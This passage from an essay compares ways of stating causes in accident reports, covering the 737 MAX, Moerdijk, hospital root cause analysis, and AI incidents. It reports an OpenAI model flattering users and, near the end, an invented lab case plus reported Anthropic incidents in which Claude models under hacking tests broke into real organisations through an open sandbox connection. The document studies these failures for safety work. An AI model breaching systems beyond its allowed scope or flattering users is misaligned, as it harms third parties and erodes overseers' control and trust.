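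Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers. OpenAI's update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In Ezell and colleagues' framework, the new score and the fresher data are system factors. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, is partly contextual, because its effect depends on what those conversations contain. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. When the model endorsed a user's bad plan, it made a cognitive error, probably a decision error.

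OpenAI's account also says that the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. None of the four kinds of system factor in Ezell and colleagues' framework covers a decision to release, although they say that their categories are not exhaustive. In Reason's model, the decision clearly belongs among the defences and the management decisions behind them. Investigators of AI incidents probably need both the framework and Reason's model, because a weak release process can also let through faults unrelated to flattery.

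OpenAI's "may have" is also weaker than the ATSB's "probably". Suppose that three changes each add 2 points to a sycophancy score, and that users notice only scores above 5. Any two changes give 4, while all three give 6. Each change is then necessary, and a company that tested them one at a time would miss the problem. But if the thumbs-up change added 6 points by itself and the others added nothing, the incident would have a single cause. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by training models with different combinations of the changes, whereas crash investigators can't rerun a flight with different combinations of factors. OpenAI's account describes no such comparison, so its list is best read as a list of possible causes.

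### Two reports on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both were Boeing 737 MAXs. On both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave it a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in chronological order in its final report of October 2019, and said that the order did not show how much each had contributed. The first was Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction. Others included the reliance on a single sensor, the absence of MCAS from pilots' manuals and training, a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly, incomplete records of problems on the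 previous flight, and the crew's difficulty in managing repeated alerts.

In its final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause. Its contributing factors were mainly about the aircraft's design and the training Boeing provided. The NTSB, which took part because an American company had built the aircraft, published its objections separately. It agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but wanted the crew's handling included too, arguing that the pilots could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures in place at the time. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor.

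The form of the report explains part of this dispute. If the NTSB was right that the crew could have recovered, both MCAS and the crew's handling pass the counterfactual test, and an unranked list can include both without a dispute over which was the main cause. Indonesia's list did include both the software and the crew. No format would have settled what broke the sensor, because that depends on evidence. The comparison is also imperfect because the crashes themselves differed. Before the second crash, for example, Boeing had told airlines how to respond to false nose-down commands.

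Indonesia's list also has a weakness. It gives the reliance on one sensor, which endangered every aircraft of the type, the same standing as one crew's incomplete records.

### Objections to lists

Critics first object that a list has no natural end, because every factor has its own causes. Under the ATSB's stop rule, investigators continue as long as they are finding significant problems that some organisation could practicably fix, and stop when nobody could reasonably be expected to act. For instance, a national shortage of training pilots might help to explain an airline's poor training, but investigators would normally mention it as background, not as a finding. Reason himself wrote in 1997 that the search for distant causes may have gone too far, but the ATSB thinks that too many investigations stop early. Most of its own find no problem at the level of the organisation, sometimes for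 lack of evidence or money, so a short list can reflect a limited budget.

The lack of a ranking is a more serious complaint, because the retailer's engineers still need to know where to start. In 1999 a Boeing 747 ran off the end of a runway in Bangkok after the captain cancelled a decision to abandon the landing. Critics of the ATSB's report said it hadn't given enough weight to the captain's action, which they considered the most critical event. The ATSB replied that it could find no reasons for that action, whereas the crew's four other contributing actions led back to procedures and training that the airline could improve. This answer is good guidance on what to repair, but it is less satisfying to someone who wants to know why that aircraft overran.

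The ATSB ranks problems by the risk they pose to future operations, grading each as critical, significant or minor. People who name a single cause are often judging that risk too. Investigators who list every factor can judge it separately, after they have settled what contributed, and can rank a problem first even if it played no part in the accident.

Lists can also make doubtful factors look as solid as certain ones. Investigators can avoid this by stating their confidence in each entry. On the scale the ATSB adopted, "virtually certain" means a probability above 99%, "very likely" above 90% and "likely" above 66%. The retailer might call it virtually certain that a narrow credential would have saved the records, very likely that a clear instruction would have, and only likely that a confirmation step would have. Grading doesn't help a reader who sees only the news coverage. The Australian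 regulator pointed out that nobody can fit a chart of many linked factors into a few seconds of television.

Finally, a list can leave each organisation waiting for the others to act. The usual remedy is to attach an action and an owner to every factor. The ATSB sends each problem to the organisation responsible and lets it choose the repair, but cannot force it to act. OpenAI was responsible for every factor it listed, which made assigning actions easier. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

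An owner may have good reason to do nothing. The first-year figures didn't justify the retailer's staff training, and Cook warns that repairs after an accident usually make a system more complex, which creates new places where faults can go unnoticed. Anthropic's December 2024 workaround was such a repair, and it hid a second error for eight months.

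## The case for describing the system of controls instead

Every part of the system may have been working as intended when the retailer's data was deleted. The database accepted a valid credential, the agent followed one reasonable reading of its instruction, and the backup program ran on schedule. An investigator can list four conditions that contributed to the loss without finding a broken part.

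In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents like this are becoming more common. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which an accident happens because the controls around a system did not keep it within safe limits, whether or not any of them failed. Safety engineers have traditionally explained accidents as chains of failures, in which one broken part or mistaken person leads to the next. A list of contributing factors can amount to a longer chain of the same kind.

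Her criticism is a little unfair to the best lists. The ATSB's investigators already look for the management decisions behind an error, as Reason's layered defences prompt them to. The criticism applies better to lists that include only things that broke or that somebody did wrong.

### An explosion in which the safety devices worked

On 3 June 2014 a reactor exploded at a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands and injured two people working nearby. Staff had replaced the reactor's catalyst pellets and were warming the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene. The liquid did not wet all the pellets. In the dry zones it reacted with them, producing heat and then gas. When the liquid in a neighbouring vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. The system worked as designed, but it also trapped the gas. The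 pressure relief devices worked too, but their designers had not allowed for pressure to rise so fast.

Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* (2017) concludes that none of the physical controls failed before the reactor and the vessel collapsed. The plant's designers had relied on tests showing that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the tests.

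*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) presents an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a safety constraint is a limit that the system must stay within, such as a maximum pressure. A controller is any person, organisation or program responsible for enforcing a constraint. Controllers act on the information they have about the system's state, which they update through feedback. If the feedback is wrong, late or missing, a controller can do something dangerous that looks correct given that information. The dangerous step may be an action, a failure to act, an action at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or one that goes on for too long or stops too soon.

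Leveson also defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. She objects that the usual methods treat individual errors as independent to keep the mathematics manageable. The retailer's risk figures had that weakness, but the retailer needed such figures to see which repair should come first, and it could not have learned this from a description of its controls without probabilities.

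### The steps of an investigation

The investigation method that goes with STAMP is CAST, or Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory. The work runs in this order:

1. Investigators name the hazard, a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are at their worst, and the constraint that should have prevented it. At Moerdijk the hazard was an explosion or fire, and one constraint was that the chemicals must be under control at all times.
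2. They draw the control structure as it stood at the time, from the physical process up to the regulator, with the instructions that go down and the feedback that comes up.
3. They begin with the physical equipment and move up one controller at a time. For each, they record its responsibilities, what it did or omitted that was unsafe, what it believed, and the circumstances it worked in.
4. They look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication between controllers, a weak safety culture, or gradual changes that made old assumptions false.
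5. They recommend changes, which often means supplying feedback that was missing.

Leveson uses the timeline mainly to raise questions. For example, next to the entry about the closed gas outlet, she asks whether the designers had noticed that keeping liquid out of the flare could conflict with letting gas reach it.

To describe each controller's beliefs, she follows Sidney Dekker's requirement that investigators explain why an action made sense to the person at the time. The Moerdijk operators turned up the heat when the reactor was already too hot because they thought it was warming too slowly, and their screens did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They ignored alarms because they expected them during a start-up. Like the designers, they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst pellets. Shell can respond to these explanations by adding a display, changing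 the alarms and testing the catalyst, whereas it can do little with the finding that its operators overheated a reactor.

An action that made sense to someone may still have been a poor decision, and Leveson leaves questions of blame to the courts. She treats phrases like "he could have" and "she should have" as signs of hindsight, but in her own analysis she applies the same counterfactual test to controls instead of people. The controls that she says "might have prevented the accident" include temperature sensors, which were too few, and relief valves, which were unsuited to a runaway reaction.

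### An invented example at an AI laboratory

In an invented case, a laboratory tests how well a model can break into computers. It runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model from reaching outside systems. A month earlier, the security staff had approved an internet connection for a different, harmless test, and the connection is still open. During the new test, the model attacks a real company's server. The model's instructions don't distinguish that server from the practice targets.

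The hazard is that a model being tested for hacking can reach computers outside the laboratory, so the constraint is that no such model may have an outside connection. The sandbox allowed a connection that was on its approved list, so it worked as specified. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point about AI that a loss can follow even when every component in a control loop operates properly.

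The sandbox confines the model. Above the sandbox, the evaluation team sets it up and starts and stops the tests, while the security staff decide which connections it may use. Management divides the work between those two groups and sets the pace. The regulator oversees the laboratory. For the model and the sandbox, "believed" means only the information that determined what the software did.

| Level | Responsibility | Feedback | What it could have believed |
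|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Complete the task within its instructions | Replies from the computers it contacts | Every computer within reach is part of the exercise |
| Sandbox | Block any connection that is not on the approved list | The list, which has no expiry dates | The old connection still has approval |
| Evaluation team | Set up each test and stop it if it goes wrong | Scores and a summary the next morning | Security closed the connection after the earlier test |
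| Security staff | Approve connections and keep outside systems out of reach | Requests to open a connection, but no notice when a test ends | The evaluation team closed the connection when it had finished |
| Management | Give each safety task an owner and enough time | A monthly count of tests and reported problems | No reported problems means that the sandboxes are secure |
| Regulator | Check that the laboratory controls its tests | A written description of the procedures, once a year | Staff follow the written procedures |

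The evaluation team and the security staff each thought the other had closed the connection, and both beliefs were consistent with the information they had. When the laboratory was small, one engineer did both jobs, so she didn't need to tell anyone whether the connection was closed. The laboratory later split the work between two groups, but nobody added a step for them to tell each other.

The recommendations follow from those gaps. The security staff should make every connection expire when its test ends, so that nobody has to remember to close it. The evaluation team should see a list of open connections before it starts a test and watch hacking tests as they run. Management should get a count of connections that no current test needs. The regulator should ask for the results of a sandbox trial as well as the written procedures.

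An investigator listing contributing factors could reach the same recommendations by asking why the connection was open, but one who asked only about the security staff might have stopped at "they forgot to close it". CAST makes reaching the recommendations more likely, because its users have to write down what neighbouring controllers believed and can then see where those beliefs conflict.

### Whether analysts agree

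If two investigators use the same method on the same accident and find different flaws, a company's repairs will depend on which investigator it hired. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports an experiment that tested for such differences with 30 people who worked in safety or a related field. Each person analysed the Uber test car's fatal collision using CAST and two other methods that look at whole systems, AcciMap and AcciNet. They repeated all three analyses four weeks later.

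For the CAST exercise, the researchers gave participants a finished control structure and a list of 17 contributing factors. Participants matched each factor to one of 14 control and feedback mechanisms and then classified the kind of failure. The researchers measured agreement with a correlation that is 1 when two analyses match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, and counted 0.8 as strong. Among ten of the more experienced participants, the median correlation between two people's analyses was 0.49 for CAST, 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap. In a typical pair of CAST analyses, one person had made 57% of the other's choices, below the researchers' 80% threshold for acceptable agreement.

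Participants did no better at agreeing with their own earlier analyses. Across all 30, the average correlation between a participant's first and second CAST analyses was 0.47.

A real investigation would probably produce less agreement, as the researchers acknowledge, because investigators would have to find the factors and draw the control structure themselves. CAST may also have led partly because its task was easier, since the AcciMap exercise required participants to draw the relationships among 37 factors. Specialists might agree more than these participants, most of whom were new to the methods and had six hours of training for all three. The experiment didn't test a simpler method, such as the five whys, so it doesn't show whether CAST is less consistent than the alternatives Leveson criticises.

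The same paper summarises a comparison of four analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, two using STAMP and two using AcciMap. The causal factors overlapped by 65% between the STAMP analyses and by 38% between the AcciMap ones, but by only 8% between the two methods. These figures are rough, since there was only one pair of analyses for each method, but they suggest that the choice of method can change the causes a report gives more than the choice of analyst does. In a healthcare study, three teams using AcciMap drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links, and they agreed less about organisational factors than about the people and processes closest to the events. If CAST has the same weakness, its users disagree most about the causes that Leveson considers most important.

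Analysts can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) compared practitioners' results with those of experts, and the correlations were again only weak to moderate for all three methods.

### Length, access and cost

A CAST report is long. Leveson's 2026 article had room for only part of the Moerdijk analysis. The retailer's engineers, with a week to get their agent running again, would struggle to read a similar analysis in full, let alone write one.

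Investigators also need to talk to people at every level, including managers. Leveson had to work from the Dutch Safety Board's report, so in many places she could only raise questions. For example, she could not learn why the plant's control software gave operators so little help during a start-up. She also had to guess at parts of Shell's organisation. She argues that this hardly matters, because somebody ought to hold each responsibility however Shell was actually organised. That is a fair defence of her recommendations, but it doesn't explain the accident, because an investigator who assumes that a plant had a safety manager can't discover that the post was empty. Outsiders investigating an AI company would have the same difficulty unless its managers agreed to answer questions.

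The method may also leave no one with a clear task. Leveson writes that nearly every part of the control structure at Moerdijk contributed to the events and could improve. She also says that all accidents have the same root cause, an inadequate control structure. Any accident would confirm that statement, so it cannot be tested in the way that defenders of a single root cause want, and nobody can act on it until investigators fill in the details.

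She replies that the details do assign tasks. The drawing shows each controller's responsibility, its authority to act and how others can hold it accountable, so investigators can address each recommendation to someone in particular. She also argues that fixing systemic problems, such as poor handling of changes, prevents a wider range of accidents than fixing one valve or one program. That is a reason to fix them, but managers at the invented laboratory would still need to decide what to do first. They should probably close the open connection today and deal with the division of work afterwards.

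There is less evidence on the resources this approach requires. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018) ran an exercise in which volunteer teams applied various methods to past accidents, and Leveson wrote her Moerdijk analysis for it. Only six of the eleven teams finished, which limits the comparison.

Leveson cites a study of a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team examined it using HAZOP, an established method in which engineers work through possible deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a gap in the automation that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Another team, which knew nothing of the fire, then examined the same design using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), STAMP's method for finding hazards in advance. This team identified the causes of the fire and the necessary repairs with less than half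 the people and in less than half the time. The result favours STPA, but it comes from one plant and doesn't show how much work a CAST investigation takes after an accident. Leveson says that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist.

AI developers might save time by drawing the control structure before anything goes wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends this because investigators could start a CAST investigation from the existing drawing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats STAMP's usefulness for AI as an open question and warns that the more detailed a model of a system is, the more easily people will mistake a passed analysis for a safe system. Investigators who reuse an old drawing could similarly mistake it for a record of what happened. If the invented laboratory's drawing showed the security staff closing every connection after a test,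 investigators would have to check whether the staff did so, or they would repeat the mistake that left the connection open.

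## Does the form of a report change what gets fixed?

Defenders of each form of report expect it to lead to better fixes, but researchers have seldom tested this directly. The closest studies come from construction, aviation and hospitals, and in all of them something else differed besides how the reports stated causes.

### One accident, three reports

In *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) gave 93 people who worked for construction companies one of three reports on the same accident, chosen at random, and asked each person for three preventive or corrective actions. In the accident, a fitter on a construction site knocked a heavy tool off a bolt near the top of a tall vessel, and the tool fell eight floors without hurting anyone.

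The first report was real, with identifying details removed. It told the events in order and concentrated on what the fitters had done wrong. For example, they hadn't tied the tool to a lanyard, although their own risk assessment called for one. The second report covered the strengths and weaknesses of five parts of the job, such as the morning briefing and the tools. The third gave each person's account word for word and listed the problems and constraints they described as contributing factors.

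Readers made about 100 proposals in response to each report:

| Proposals | Events in order | Parts of the job | Everyone's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those aimed at people | 27 | 8 | 5 |
| Of these, statements that someone should have acted differently | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Of these, calls for punishment | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes to the physical workplace | 7 | 16 | 6 |

One reader of the first report wanted the company to dismiss the crew immediately. But more than half of the 27 proposals were statements such as "Workers should have used the tool lanyards", which express blame but don't suggest a repair. Without those, the counts are 12, 2 and 1. Most proposals from readers of each report were about the system.

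Readers who blamed people less didn't always propose better fixes. Readers of the third report blamed people least, yet they proposed no more changes to the physical workplace than readers of the first. Only readers of the second report, which had separate headings for tools and for the work environment, proposed noticeably more. Readers may have proposed something for each heading they saw.

The main weakness is that the reports contained different facts. Heraghty wrote the second and third for the experiment and included background that the first left out, so readers may have responded to the background rather than the style. Heraghty and colleagues reply that an investigator's style determines which facts go into a report. That fairly describes how companies write reports, but the experiment still can't isolate the effect of style. The statistical result is also less secure than it looks,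 because the significance test treated the proposals as independent. Each reader could make three, so the 27 proposals aimed at people could have come from as few as nine readers.

The experiment also didn't compare a single root cause with a plain list of contributing factors. The first report was a story about mistakes, but a report can name one root cause without blaming anyone, as Anthropic did for each of its three bugs.

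### Airlines with varied accidents

In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Haunschild and Sullivan used safety records instead of readers' proposals. They studied 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997 and sorted the causes in the NTSB's reports into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and bad weather. They wanted to know whether an airline had fewer accidents after a run of events with varied causes or after a run with similar causes.

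They measured variety as

−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the causes that belong to category *i*. An accident with one cause scores 0. Two mechanical faults and a pilot error score 0.64, while a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error score 1.10. The measure therefore depends on how many kinds of cause there were, and not only on how many causes. When Haunschild and Sullivan simply counted causes, they got similar but weaker results.

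They then compared each airline's variety of causes over the previous three years with its rate of accidents and incidents, adjusting for its size, age and profits and for the number and severity of its earlier events. The average rate was about 4.1 per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with a rate 0.88 lower. The same increase in variety across all of an airline's events was associated with a rate 1.66 lower.

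An airline executive described two accidents that his company had within a year. In one, a pilot had taken off without de-icing the aircraft, and in the other, mechanics had forgotten to replace covers on the engines. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline noticed that everyone involved had been hurrying because the company put so much emphasis on leaving on time. If ice had caused both accidents, the airline might only have issued a reminder about de-icing.

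Variety across events mainly benefited specialist airlines, which fly few types of aircraft. It did not benefit the large major carriers, whose rates fell as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that complex organisations have more trouble using complex information.

One of their results supports naming a single cause. When accidents had only one cause, airlines that had suffered more accidents of a given kind later had fewer of that kind. This did not happen when accidents had two or three causes. So naming a single cause may work well for failures like Anthropic's bugs, each of which did harm by itself, and badly for failures like the retailer's deletion.

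This is the best evidence that airlines learn from varied causes, but it is little help in deciding how investigators should write them down. The NTSB investigated all these events under the same legal duty to determine a probable cause, so the form of the reports hardly varied. An accident with six reported causes may have been more complicated than one with fewer, or its investigators may have looked harder. Haunschild and Sullivan got the same results when they compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines probably don't explain them. But they had no record of what the airlines fixed. They also found fewer pilot errors after accidents with varied causes, but couldn't tell whether pilots had improved or investigators had become less ready to blame them.

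### Root cause analysis in hospitals

Root cause analysis is a family of techniques, including the five whys, that hospitals borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required such an analysis after serious events since 1997, so hospitals have carried out far more of these analyses than any experiment could.

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 analyses done at a 750-bed American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. A typical team had six to eight members, met once or twice and finished within 60 days. The teams proposed remedies in only 106 of them. The hospital's final verdict on each case was whether staff had met the standard of care. If they had, the hospital could close the case with no action, even though a hazard might remain.

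Kellogg and colleagues report 499 remedies from the 106 cases in their paper's text and results table, although the abstract gives 731. The most common were training (20.0%), process changes (19.6%) and reminders about an existing policy (15.2%). Changes to the physical environment made up 4.8%, and changes to computer systems 4.6%.

In one case, a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. The analysts decided that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was effective as written, attributed the event partly to human error, and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. The hospital had 25 cases of objects left inside patients over the eight years, and they kept occurring even though a team analysed each one.

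Kellogg and colleagues blame weak remedies. Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard by design. If they can't, they guard against it, and they use warnings only as a last resort. The retailer could remove the hazard by limiting what the agent's credential allows, or guard against it with an approval screen. Training employees to write clearer instructions is closer to a warning.

The evidence that events recurred is weak. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 objects in eight years is roughly one for every 11,000 operations, or three a year. With numbers that small, chance could hide even a large improvement. There was also no comparison hospital, so nobody knows how many objects surgeons would have left behind without the analyses. The ranking of remedies also has limited evidence behind it. Kellogg and colleagues based their version on the views of front-line staff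 and safety experts, and they say that no trial has tested root cause analysis or the remedies it produces.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a cataract operation. The analysts found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital's plan included a new protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later another patient there received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

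Peerally and colleagues' first complaint is that the name "root cause analysis" suggests that an event has one root cause. But the analysts in the lens case had found two contributing factors, so a longer list might not have helped. The actions all depended on people remembering to be careful.

Most of the other problems that Peerally and colleagues describe would remain if a hospital dropped the words "root cause". They write that local teams often lack training in investigation, work to a deadline, and may stop at a cause that suits everyone involved. Hospitals have few incentives to check whether staff carry out the plan afterwards, and estimates of the share of actions completed range from 45% to 70%. Some hazards come from manufacturers of drugs and equipment, whom a hospital can't order to change anything. Their paper is an argument from existing research, not a new study, and they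 still call root cause analysis promising.

Root cause analysis in hospitals is also a poor test of naming one cause, because the teams often found more than one. Kellogg and colleagues describe the method's aim as finding contributing factors, and the cases with remedies averaged 4.7 remedies each. The remedies were mostly weak, even though the reports were often closer to a list of factors than to a single cause.

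### What the NHS changed

England's National Health Service (NHS) has since replaced its national rules for investigating incidents. The Serious Incident Framework of 2015 classified an incident as a "Serious Incident" if it crossed a threshold of severity. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* abolished the category and the threshold. Under the new framework, organisations should respond proportionately, to learn and improve, and a severe outcome no longer determines by itself how they investigate.

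The investigation tools also changed. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) endorses SEIPS, a framework for examining the whole system in which staff work, including their tasks, equipment and surroundings. All the national investigation tools now follow it, although an organisation may use another systems-based framework if its staff have the training.

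NHS England changed both which incidents organisations investigate and how they investigate them. If patients become safer, researchers will struggle to tell how much of the improvement came from describing causes differently.

So far the evaluations mostly record opinions. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) found that staff were positive about the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) but needed more resources and support to use it consistently (*Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift under patient safety incident investigation framework*, 2025). The law firm Weightmans, summarising the findings, mentions a gap between knowing about the new tools and having the expertise to use them. Responding to HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, NHS England said it was revising its training standards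 and had commissioned work on oversight.

Health Innovation Network's *GP PSIRF Year 2 Formative Evaluation Report* (2026) evaluates a pilot in general practice, using 36 survey responses, interviews and focus groups with 30 people at the pilot sites, and interviews with four patient safety partners. They broadly supported the framework and thought it could replace a culture of blame. These views don't show that practices fixed problems any better, though the framework may well reduce blame and may encourage staff to report more.

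The clearest figures on outcomes come from *PSIRF in the independent sector*, a review by IHPN, the trade body for independent healthcare providers. In one project, staff used SEIPS to examine all inpatient falls together and found causes such as hazards in the surroundings, poor communication and patients' need to reach the toilet. After changes across the system, falls dropped from 36 in one year to 14 in the next, or from 3.5 to 1.4 per 1,000 bed days. The falls that still happened were not significantly less severe. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single project with no comparison group, and a trade body had reason to choose a success. The staff also reviewed every fall together, which Peerally and colleagues had recommended for reasons unrelated to how a report states causes.

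The campaigning charity Patient Safety Learning has called for a full evaluation of the plans that organisations write under the framework. Better evidence may come from the Response Study, which examines the framework. England's National Institute for Health and Care Research funded the study from May 2022 to May 2026.

### Form, inquiry and remedy

When an incident recurs, the form of the causal statement may have misled the people making repairs. The investigators may instead have done a poor job, or the organisation may have chosen weak remedies or never carried them out. A simple model with invented numbers helps to compare these explanations. Suppose that a hospital's investigators find conditions that account for 80% of the risk of leaving a sponge in a patient, that staff carry out 60% of the remedies, and that each remedy removes 20% of the risk it addresses. The total risk falls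 by

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096,

or about 10%. If a fuller list of causes raised the first figure from 80% to 95%, the risk would fall by about 11%. If the hospital kept the shorter list but chose remedies that removed 80% of the risk they addressed, it would fall by 38%. Carrying out every one of the original weak remedies would give 16%.

In this model, the form of a report matters little unless it also changes which remedies people choose. Heraghty and colleagues' experiment is a reason to think it can, although headings that remind people to think about equipment may influence that choice more than a list of contributing factors does.

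The quality of the inquiry varies even when the form of the report stays the same. Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway studied differences between investigators using the same method (*Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators using a common methodology*), and the people who analysed the Uber collision with CAST also often disagreed. A team that meets twice can list contributing factors as superficially as it can name a root cause.

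These explanations also affect one another. An investigator who must name one cause may stop at the first plausible one, while an investigator with a blank table of factors may keep looking. If so, the table would improve the investigation before anyone read the report. None of these studies tested this, because Heraghty and colleagues gave people finished reports, and Haunschild and Sullivan studied reports from one agency.

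Of the three explanations, weak remedies have the most support in the hospital research. That support comes mainly from expert judgement and cases like the two wrong lenses, so it is far from proof. But it suggests that an organisation choosing between one root cause and a list of contributing factors should worry at least as much about whether its fixes depend on people being careful.

### How far this applies to AI developers

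None of these studies used reports on AI incidents, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Jin and colleagues' evaluation of their tool for finding root causes comes closest, but it covered failures in ordinary software.

The hospital research applies best where people investigate their own organisation. AI developers usually write their own post-incident reports, often while they are trying to get a product back into service, so they are also tempted to settle on a convenient cause. They have less excuse for weak remedies than a hospital, which can't redesign a drug company's packaging, because they can change their own software for every user at once, as Anthropic did when it replaced the faulty shortcut in its compiler. The retailer is more like the hospital, because it depends on a model that another company built.

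"Training" means different things in hospitals and AI development. A hospital has to repeat training when new staff arrive, and even experienced nurses forget things. A developer that retrains a model changes every copy of it. Retraining is therefore probably a stronger remedy than a staff meeting, but it is weaker than a limit that works whatever the model does, such as a narrow credential. Adding a line to an agent's standing instructions telling it to be careful is much closer to putting up a poster in a hospital.

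The airline results are harder to apply to AI. Haunschild and Sullivan had reports from an outside agency, a legal definition of an accident and a count of every departure. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. A developer that improves its monitoring will therefore record more incidents even if its systems have become safer.

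It is also unclear which airlines an AI developer resembles, and nobody has tested whether the comparison holds. A small company running one model on one kind of hardware looks like a specialist airline, and might learn a good deal from its own varied failures. A large developer with many products looks more like a major carrier. If the comparison holds, the large developer would learn mainly from failures across the industry, which it can do only if other companies publish theirs.

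### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could isolate the effect of a report's form by keeping the facts the same. One team would investigate a real incident, and an editor would write two reports from the same evidence. One report would open with a root cause and list the other conditions below it. The other would list all the conditions in chronological order, without ranking them. Engineers from several companies would each receive one report at random and propose repairs. Judges who didn't know which report an engineer had read would grade each repair by whether it removed the hazard, guarded against it or only warned people. This design would be cheap and would correct the main flaw in Heraghty and colleagues' experiment.

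The first trial would miss any effect the form has on investigators, so a second trial would have to assign the form before the inquiry began. Companies would agree to have investigators name one root cause for a random half of their incidents and list every contributing factor for the other half. Investigators would get the same time, access and training for both halves. Researchers would record the repairs each company promised, check after six months which ones it had made, and count repeat incidents for a year.

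A trial comparing the two forms of report would need many incidents. Suppose 20% of incidents recur within a year after a report that names one cause, and a list of contributing factors would cut this to 10%. Researchers would need about 200 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If lists cut the rate only to 15%, researchers would need about 900 in each group. Serious AI incidents are too rare for that at any one company, so the trial would have to combine several companies or begin with minor failures.

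Researchers would also have to define a repeat before they started. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or several, and the definition could determine the result. For example, the retailer might narrow the agent's credential, and the agent might later delete the same records through the spare maintenance account. The repair succeeded if a repeat means "a deletion through an overly broad agent credential", but failed if a repeat means "any unintended deletion by an agent". The narrower definition would favour reports that name one cause, because it counts only the failure that the named cause explains.

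The trial could also separate the effect of the report's form from the effect of stronger remedies. In a random half of the cases in each group, the company would have to make at least one repair that removes the hazard or guards against it. If lists prevented more repeat incidents only in the cases without this rule, companies could adopt the rule and keep whichever form of report they preferred.

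## Can investigators find the cause of a model's behaviour? Anthropic's four incidents

A trial like that can only compare ways of stating causes that investigators have already found. Causes are harder to find when the fault lies in something a model learned than when it lies in the surrounding software, as with Anthropic's three bugs of 2025. Within six weeks in 2026, Anthropic published two different accounts of why Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests.

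### From operational failure to misalignment

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three intrusions that the company had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Anthropic said the post reflected its current understanding. Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the company called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment. According to Financial Express' *How Anthropic's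 Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations*, Anthropic found no model pursuing a goal of its own and thought that most had been mistaken about whether their surroundings were real.

This explanation spread quickly. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported as fact that one model had believed it was in a simulation. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, treated the misconfiguration as the direct cause.

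On 9 September the company revised its account in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents:

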